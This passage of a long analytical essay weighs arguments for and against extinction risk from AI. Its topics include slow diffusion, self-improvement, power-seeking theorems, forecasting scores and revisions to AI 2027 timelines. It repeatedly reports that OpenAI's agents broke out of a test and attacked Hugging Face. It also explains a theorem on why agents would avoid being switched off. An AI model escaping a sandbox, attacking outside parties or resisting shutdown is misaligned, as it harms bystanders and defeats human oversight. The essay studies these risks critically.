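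They reach this conclusion by distinguishing capability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning. Roughly, capability is what a system can do when given a task, and power is how much it can change in the world. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the problem with using one word for both. If intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, then Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person alive, closely followed by Xi Jinping. Presidents achieve their goals because armies and officials obey them, and nobody else would gain that obedience by scoring higher on a reasoning test.

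People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable system will automatically gain power, so they concentrate on how to keep control of a system that already has both. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor think safety depends mainly on the institutions, incentives and regulation that lie between capability and power.

In the essay, the two men expect transformative effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly and are especially careful where mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which the legal review site Jotwell illustrates with a language model. Building a better model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

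Businesses' experience so far fits this fairly well. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, only 37% reported that AI was adding to operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. Forecasts of AI's social effects also have a poor record. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI did not happen. They also discuss a 2021 essay about the world of 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of AI 2027. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. His errors about society support their case against inferring disaster from capability alone, though his technical accuracy is a problem for sceptics whose argument depends on AI progress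 stalling.

Slow diffusion protects people from some dangers much more than others. Mass unemployment requires millions of employers to adopt AI, but an AI could escape from its developer before any other company uses it. In their 2025 guide the two men wrote that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The following July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. The two men could reasonably reply that a test with a way out to the internet is already a kind of deployment, but then the decades of gradual adoption offer no protection against that kind.

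For accidents of this kind, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary safety engineering: audits, monitoring, fail-safes and the principle of least privilege, which means giving each system only the access its task requires. The July attack arguably supports their approach, if LeCun is right to blame the sandboxes. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) similarly blames people who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention.

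Critics reply that commercial pressure may lead companies to remove the barriers themselves, and dkalish thinks profit and the race between the United States and China will do this. Critics also reply that AI may take over supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI, but theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't learn to manage other AIs too. If that is right, a company could save money by removing the last people in a position to object.

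The third reply comes from Conitzer, a computer scientist, who argues that people would struggle to tell a superintelligent system what they wanted, even if it were willing to obey, because it would have options they had never imagined and had no concepts to describe. Least privilege has the same weakness as instructions, because an engineer can only withhold access that she knows to be dangerous.

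The "normal technology" view also denies the risk less firmly than it first appears to. The essay is presented as a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it, and the prediction depends partly on people following the prescription. In the guide, the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to the systems, so that an AI can't remove them by redesigning itself. Whether those limits exist in 2040 depends on what companies and governments build before then.

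The essay describes only what its authors consider the median outcome, and gives no probabilities. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% also expects humanity to survive in the median case. The two men think nobody can produce a reliable figure, but their picture of the most likely future doesn't contradict one of 10%. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of what they say about benchmarks and slow adoption, but still expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology.

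### Could AI improve itself beyond human control?

Recursive self-improvement, which Coxon fears, could leave institutions with months to adapt instead of decades. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and by November 2026 people well outside the field were discussing it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexander Wang, head of AI at LeCun's former employer Meta, as saying that "superintelligence is arriving". In *AI #195*, Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

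Klainerman accepts that AI already improves itself in a limited sense. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own software and tests each change on programming problems. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that its developers use to train the model it runs on. In every case people supplied the goal and the scoring method.

He compares building a process that improves AI without people to creating life in a laboratory. Biologists have spent seventy years trying to get ordinary chemicals to form a system that copies itself and evolves. They can make many of the parts, but reactions that work alone often fail when combined. He expects a similar difficulty in joining AI's separate improvements into one independent process. He also asks what "loss function", the measure of error that a system learns to reduce, could have led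 anyone to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks, because those biologists start with non-living chemicals, whereas AI companies start with systems that already write software, and the companies can withdraw human help gradually. The question about loss functions also has an uncomfortable answer for the sceptics, since natural selection didn't select for knowledge of quantum mechanics either, yet it produced the brains that discovered it.

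The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the case for an intelligence explosion assumes sustained rapid growth without good evidence, and that several things would normally slow such growth, including bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. Computer chips are the standard example of this difficulty. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

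How far self-improvement can go depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round makes an AI 10 points better on some scale, and each later round yields 70% as much as the last. The gains are 10, 7, 4.9 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 33 points. If each round instead yields 10% *more* than the last, the total passes 150 points after ten rounds and 1,600 after thirty. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect the first pattern, but nobody has measured how quickly the gains shrink or grow for AI systems that do research.

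The chip example also contains the best reply to him. Chips kept improving for decades because companies hired enough researchers to make up for the increasing difficulty. If an AI could do the research, AI companies could add researchers much faster by copying it. They would then run short of something else, probably the computing power needed for experiments.

For now, AI doesn't seem able to do all the work of AI research. A project that Narayanan and Kapoor list among their essays in *at a glance* reports that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". In two case studies on unpublished research questions, the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very little evidence, though, and engineering is a large part of AI research.

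Even if Thorstad and Klainerman are completely right about runaway growth, much of the extinction argument remains. That argument depends on AI surpassing people at most tasks, and human researchers could build such AI slowly. Slow progress would give everyone more time to notice problems, but this would help only if they then acted.

Thorstad also doubts that AI systems would tend to seek power. The formal version of this idea is a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner (the researcher who later backed Coxon) and colleagues. In a simple example, an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goals rank the four outcomes at random, being switched off comes first only a quarter of the time. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, being switched off comes first only 1% of the time, so almost any goal gives the agent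 a reason to stay on.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, Thorstad argues that results like this don't establish that real AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. One obvious gap is that developers don't choose goals at random, since they train systems to be helpful and to accept correction. Another is that a system could try to avoid being shut down without trying to take over. OpenAI didn't choose goals at random either, and its agents still attacked another company. So training can fail to produce the intended goals, but the attack is weak evidence that training tends to produce ambitions to disempower humanity.

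### Would an AI be able to kill everyone?

Some sceptics accept that AI could become superintelligent but doubt that it would wipe people out. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that cleverer species naturally exterminate less clever ones. Land plants helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere, and many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than plants. In their account, one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and today's AI does none of these.

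Their best argument is that AI needs people to mine metals, run power stations and build chips, so a superintelligence would presumably see that killing everyone would destroy it too. It could survive without people only once the whole supply chain had been automated, and the four sceptics, one of whom is a vice-president at Google, see each step towards that as a chance for people to intervene.

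This argument holds only while AI needs human workers, as they admit. Once everything is automated, they write, an AI "could decide that humans are superfluous". Businesses have strong reasons to automate each step, and every step will look like an ordinary investment, so it isn't obvious who would stop the process. The argument is also much stronger against extinction than against loss of control. An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still control them.

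Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, looked at how AI might kill everyone through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that the threat "cannot be ruled out" but that an actor would have to overcome "significant constraints". Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the intent to do so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and a way to survive without humans.

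The list is useful, but the danger doesn't require everything on it. People who wanted to kill everyone could use an AI that had no such aim, and neither they nor the AI would need to survive afterwards.

Marcus complains that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it will happen. Such knowledge matters when judging claims like the one Broad and Metz make in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that a gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life. Hostile states have long been suspected of holding anthrax, yet humanity has survived. Nearly all the difficulty is in distributing it, which a better recipe wouldn't solve.

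Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the same reporters that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that he worries much more about an escaped virus. The two fears overlap, because one of the main warnings about AI is that it could help someone make such a virus.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Richards and colleagues also argue that preventing extinction from AI shouldn't be a global priority, even though such an extinction is possible. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funding for one risk leaves less for another. They would rather that effort went to surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They also think the remedies for different risks can conflict. A ban on releasing powerful models openly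 might help contain a rogue AI, but it could make the industry less transparent and strengthen the largest companies.

Other critics think the distraction suits the industry. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed. Some AI researchers are also tired of exaggeration. In the UCL survey, 5.1% of respondents named hype as their biggest worry, more than named existential risk.

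Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three online experiments, planned and registered in advance, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Those who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

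This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction leaves less for everything else. It doesn't address the claim about institutions. Voters can worry about both problems, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on facial recognition. Participants also saw a few headlines in a survey, which is very different from the coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. Testing the claim about institutions would require comparing laws, budgets and research grants from before and after extinction became a public issue.

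The distraction argument also depends on the risk being small. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little on because it is so unlikely. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century would reject the comparison, and might say that the other issues are the distraction. So the argument can help people set priorities if they already consider the risk tiny, but it isn't evidence that the risk is tiny.

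### Lower risk, later risk or lower priority?

These arguments would change different numbers. Suppose a reader gives a 70% chance that AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2050, and a 90% chance that it does by 2100. If it does, she sees a 40% chance that its goals are wrong, a 50% chance that it then gains the means to override people, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it. Multiplying these three gives a 10% chance that humans lose control, which she assumes would happen soon after AI surpasses them. If humans lose control, she gives a 30% chance that everyone dies. The table shows her estimates if she accepts one argument at a time. All the figures are invented.

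| Argument she accepts | What she changes | Loss of control by 2050 | Loss of control by 2100 | Everyone dies by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% | 9% | 2.7% |
| Current methods will stall | AI surpasses humans: 20% by 2050, 80% by 2100 | 2% | 8% | 2.4% |
| Self-improvement will be slow | AI surpasses humans: 40% by 2050, 85% by 2100; nobody stops it: 40% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Institutions will keep AI from gaining power | AI gains the means: 20%; nobody stops it: 20% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
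| AI will need people | Everyone dies after loss of control: 10% | 7% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Extinction is a distraction | Her priorities | 7% | 9% | 2.7% |

The capability argument cuts her estimate for 2050 by more than two thirds but hardly changes her estimate for 2100. LeCun also expects the next kind of AI to be easier to control, which could lower the risk further, but that is a separate claim, and language models' failures aren't evidence for it. Delay could also lower the 2100 estimate if researchers used the extra decades to learn how to give AI the right goals, but the table doesn't include any such progress.

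Narayanan and Kapoor's argument lowers her estimates of losing control for both dates far more than any other argument does. It is mainly about how companies, regulators and armies will behave, and a machine-learning researcher's opinion on that subject deserves no special weight.

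## Are forecasts of extinction too unreliable to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't act on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, whether high or low, because nobody has good enough evidence for these estimates. They allow that this could in theory change. They also accept that someone can sensibly give a probability to an event that has never happened, and they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

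Narayanan and Kapoor set a high standard because they are writing about governments. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask the same about AI, because a percentage looks like the output of a method even when it is a guess. They argue that a state must justify limiting people's freedom, and shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is restricting the open release of AI models, which would immediately harm the people and companies that benefit from open models in order to protect against a speculative danger.

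### Past cases, theory and judgement

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%, a difference the insurer can tolerate. Choosing comparable cases is much harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases helps predict whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

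Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the chance of extinction reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern until an attack kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern holds across three orders of magnitude and the calculation assumes that it continues for another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. Nobody has nearly as much data on deaths caused by AI, and any such data would describe only today's systems.

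A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has watched an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The closest equivalent in AI is an attempt to predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people would stay in control.

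Forecasters then have to rely on their own judgement, which differs widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers that look like zero on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everybody by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

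titotal suggests several causes for the spread, and one is simple multiplication. Two people who differ by a factor of three on each of four steps end up 81 times apart. Long chains can also mislead one person working alone. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, by imagining six stages and giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won it, and Silver's likeliest mistake was to treat the stages as more separate than they were. A candidate who gets through three of them is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

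The way a question is asked can affect forecasts even more than the reasoning behind them. In one case, the median estimate among college graduates fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in odds.

### How forecasters keep score

If someone had forecast AI disasters accurately for decades, a government might reasonably trust their next forecast without knowing how they arrived at it. Researchers measure a forecaster's record with scoring rules, which compare each forecast with what happened.

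The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Defined this way, lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast | Brier penalty if it doesn't happen | Brier penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't happen | Log penalty if it happens |
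|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

A forecast of 1% is 10,000 times higher than a forecast of 1 in a million. But if the event doesn't happen, the 1% forecast scores worse by too little to notice among the scores for ordinary forecasts about elections or wars.

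Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it can be to detect overestimates of rare events from a forecaster's score. Two forecasters, F and G, each forecast their own set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score.

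The figures are so large because G's fault has so little effect on its score. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the two forecasters give identical forecasts on the other 99. On that one event, G's extra penalty averages 0.0025 under the logarithmic rule and about 0.00003 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the extra penalty is 0.000025 under the logarithmic rule and about 0.0000003 under the Brier rule.

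Luck easily hides differences of this size, because even a perfect forecaster who says 70% will look wrong three times in ten. Longer records reduce the effect of luck slowly, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many forecasts to detect. With the logarithmic rule the gap shrinks with the square of G's minimum forecast, so the number of forecasts needed grows as one over its fourth power. For a minimum of 0.01, that is 100 million. With the Brier rule the gap shrinks with the cube, which gives one over the sixth power, or a trillion. (This leaves out constant factors. Putting them in gives roughly two billion and two trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor aren't exaggerating.)

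### Scoring only the rare events

The arithmetic is right, but much of the result comes from the setup of the comparison. F and G forecast different events, and one may get an easier set. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough with either rule. Even then, F and G agree on some 99,000 of the forecasts, so those don't help show which forecaster is better.

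It makes more sense to look only at events to which someone gave a very low probability. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happened. If 1% was right every time, the chance of this result was 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So 300 forecasts are enough to provide some evidence that 1% was too high, and higher estimates can be tested with fewer.

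| Probability given each time | Forecasts with no occurrence before the chance of that falls to 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

Narayanan and Kapoor say that systematic overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". This is wrong as a general claim. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance to each of about thirty disasters and none happened, the forecaster would look poorly calibrated, and a 10% risk is high enough to make governments consider drastic measures. The method does miss smaller errors. The events to which G gives 1% have a true probability of 0.5% on average, so one or two in 300 would normally happen, and G would usually pass the test.

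The result would depend on which 300 events are counted. A long list of coups, epidemics and bank failures could show that someone overestimates the risk of rare events in general, but not whether they overestimate the risk from superintelligence. Forecasts of AI disasters would be more relevant, but they aren't independent of each other. If developers turn out to be good at controlling their systems, hundreds of predicted disasters could fail to happen for that same reason, and the whole list would then provide little more evidence than a single forecast. The problem of finding comparable cases therefore remains, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about track records much better than the thought experiment does.

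### Are the estimates too high?

They also suspect that the published figures are inflated. They point out that AI researchers are self-selected and that hobbyist forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruists, who often worry about AI. A high p(doom) has also become a way to show commitment within AI safety. A few elections would expose bias in a community of election forecasters, but there is no similar test to correct bias in forecasts of extinction.

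They also think the logarithmic scoring rule leads unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range, because it penalizes a forecast of zero infinitely if the event happens. They say more precisely in a footnote that the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The middle figure is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.34%, which is 34 times as high. The mean is the forecast these beliefs imply, because if there were many worlds of each kind, in equal numbers, 0.34% of them would end in extinction. So this argument doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

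For distant events, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, since no one can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. In tests on questions such as the effect of Covid-19 policies, this worked as well as ordinary scoring. But it depends on forecasters having no easier way to guess what the others will say, and the 2022 medians, which are now public, give them one. Future estimates could gather around the old ones without anyone having learned anything. Experts would then appear to agree more than they do, though this wouldn't by itself raise the estimates.

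titotal describes a more convincing source of inflation and calls it "humility bias". Asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption within fifty years, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes says that 99% confidence in either direction would be arrogant, and settles on 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. A person can know very little about a subject and still have good reason to think an event very unlikely.

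Other biases lead people to underestimate the risk, such as expecting the future to resemble the present and avoiding frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are reasons for underestimation, but they find them less persuasive and don't discuss them. Showing that estimates are too high overall requires weighing the biases in both directions, so their argument would be incomplete even if all the reasons they give for overestimation were sound.

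### Does not knowing favour doing nothing?

Forecasters who defend these numbers say that words are worse because people interpret them differently. One reader takes "very unlikely" to mean one in a thousand and another takes it to mean one in ten, whereas two people who say 0.1% and 10% know that they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misread numbers as well. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. In their view, experts put precise-looking figures on vague fears, which policymakers then read as vague fears again.

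Defenders also value the changes in a forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. An official could learn from that rise even if no single value was exactly right. But wars between neighbours have many precedents, and forecasters could see the troops gathering. Extinction estimates could be useful in the same way only if forecasters knew which events should change their estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned participants found very few such events.

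The most important reply is that ignorance doesn't make a risk small. If no past cases or theory support an estimate of 10%, none support one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this, saying that even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high but that nobody can know. They are less careful about policy, writing that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that it is easier to judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to measure the risk. That is true of many risks, but they would still need evidence that restrictions raise this one, which they left for a later essay.

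Doing nothing also involves an estimate. Almost anyone would restrict AI if extinction were 50% likely without restrictions, and almost no one would if it were one in a trillion. A government that leaves AI alone is treating the risk as lower than whatever level would change its mind, even if no official ever writes the level down. (How high that level should be depends on what the restrictions cost and how well they work.)

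Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides don't carry the same burden of proof. People who want the state to restrict freedom must justify their risk estimates and address suspicions that those estimates are inflated, while those who want no restrictions have nothing to justify. If someone argued for limiting freedom because the risk is *low*, Narayanan and Kapoor would examine that estimate just as strictly.

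This is a reasonable rule about who has to make the case in public, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. It also counts only the freedom that the state takes away. The agents in OpenAI's test attacked Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part. If people shouldn't have to accept restrictions they could reasonably reject, it isn't obvious why dangers should be treated differently. The rule is most persuasive against a long halt to AI development, which would burden a great many people, and much less persuasive against, say, a duty to report accidents.

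Another reader of the essay raised an objection that would apply even if the numbers were accurate. Policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and p(doom) doesn't include that. With asteroids, one can calculate the danger if people do nothing and then how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because without human action there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, makes the same complaint about forecasts in general and recommends asking conditional questions, such as how the forecast would change under different investments or diplomatic agreements.

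RAND's researchers also recommend using forecasts of AGI to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. This approach avoids false precision, but it still requires rough judgements of probability, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for.

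### How the 2022 forecasters have done

The tournament's shorter-term questions have begun to resolve, so people can now check forecasting skill against results. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 169 participants' predictions.

Everyone underestimated AI. On four measures of progress, this is how much probability each group had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

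| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four questions, and the logarithmic rule measures by how much. If the questions are independent, multiplying each group's four probabilities gives its probability for the whole set of results. The experts' figure is about 65 times the superforecasters'. This ratio is too high because the questions aren't independent. Faster progress in language models probably contributed to all four surprises.

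The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but were more accurate only on AI. This suggests that at least part of their success with AI came from a general optimism about technology.

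Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The Institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. That fits the suspicion that forecasters overestimate the probability of rare events, though these events were much less strange than human extinction.

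The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, although it still didn't beat the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that combining many forecasts would improve them. They also wrote that anyone who insists on using extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse. The tournament's results don't support that preference, and its results on AI favor the experts.

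The Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. A government that asked the best short-term forecasters about the risk of extinction would therefore get no clear answer. But 38 questions measure skill only roughly, so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

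### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, is one of the most widely discussed forecasts about AI. In the scenario, AI companies automate coding and then AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). Kokotajlo and his co-authors already forecast somewhat later dates than the scenario's when they published it.

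The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantities it had predicted for 2025 advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It expected a score of 85% on a well-known programming test by the middle of the year, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The overall grade depends a good deal on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but the project prefers the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. The project also found an error in one of its original graphs. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted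 by the project's model.

Their forecasts of what comes next moved later during 2025, then earlier. One 2025 update put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than do without it. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

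 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that better methods had also made them somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later they changed their minds much more sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%.

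Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which would put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

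If that is right, their model failed badly. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%. The logarithmic rule gives that forecast a penalty of at least 3.2, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%. The forecast covered only the next three months and was about AI progress, their own speciality.

It is too early to score the forecast, though, because the acceleration is an estimate that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that such forecasts are far too aggressive. On real work inside those companies, AI reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks that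 take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are more than thirty times longer, and the original AI 2027 figures are more than a hundred times longer. Naam and METR could both be right, because they are measuring different things at different companies, and AI might fail at most long tasks but still save researchers a great deal of time on short ones.

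In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report, and thinks they should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same acceleration.

### From capabilities to extinction

If Lifland and colleagues turn out to be right about 2027, that should raise estimates of extinction risk only by a limited amount. Most of the argument for extinction starts with AI surpassing humans, and accurate forecasts of AI progress support that first claim. Someone who thought superhuman AI had a 50% chance of arriving this century, and then sees it arrive, should double their estimate of extinction risk if nothing else changes. Someone who gave it a 90% chance should raise their estimate by only a ninth. The typical sceptic in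 the Forecasting Research Institute's debate gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. For such a person, complete success in forecasting capabilities would raise the estimated risk of extinction from 0.12% to 0.13%.

An early arrival could matter more than this suggests, because it leaves less time to learn how to control such systems and to build institutions that could stop them. A sceptic who had counted on decades of preparation would have good reason to raise the later probabilities too. The size of the increase depends on how well companies and governments cope with less time to prepare, which test scores and revenue figures don't measure.

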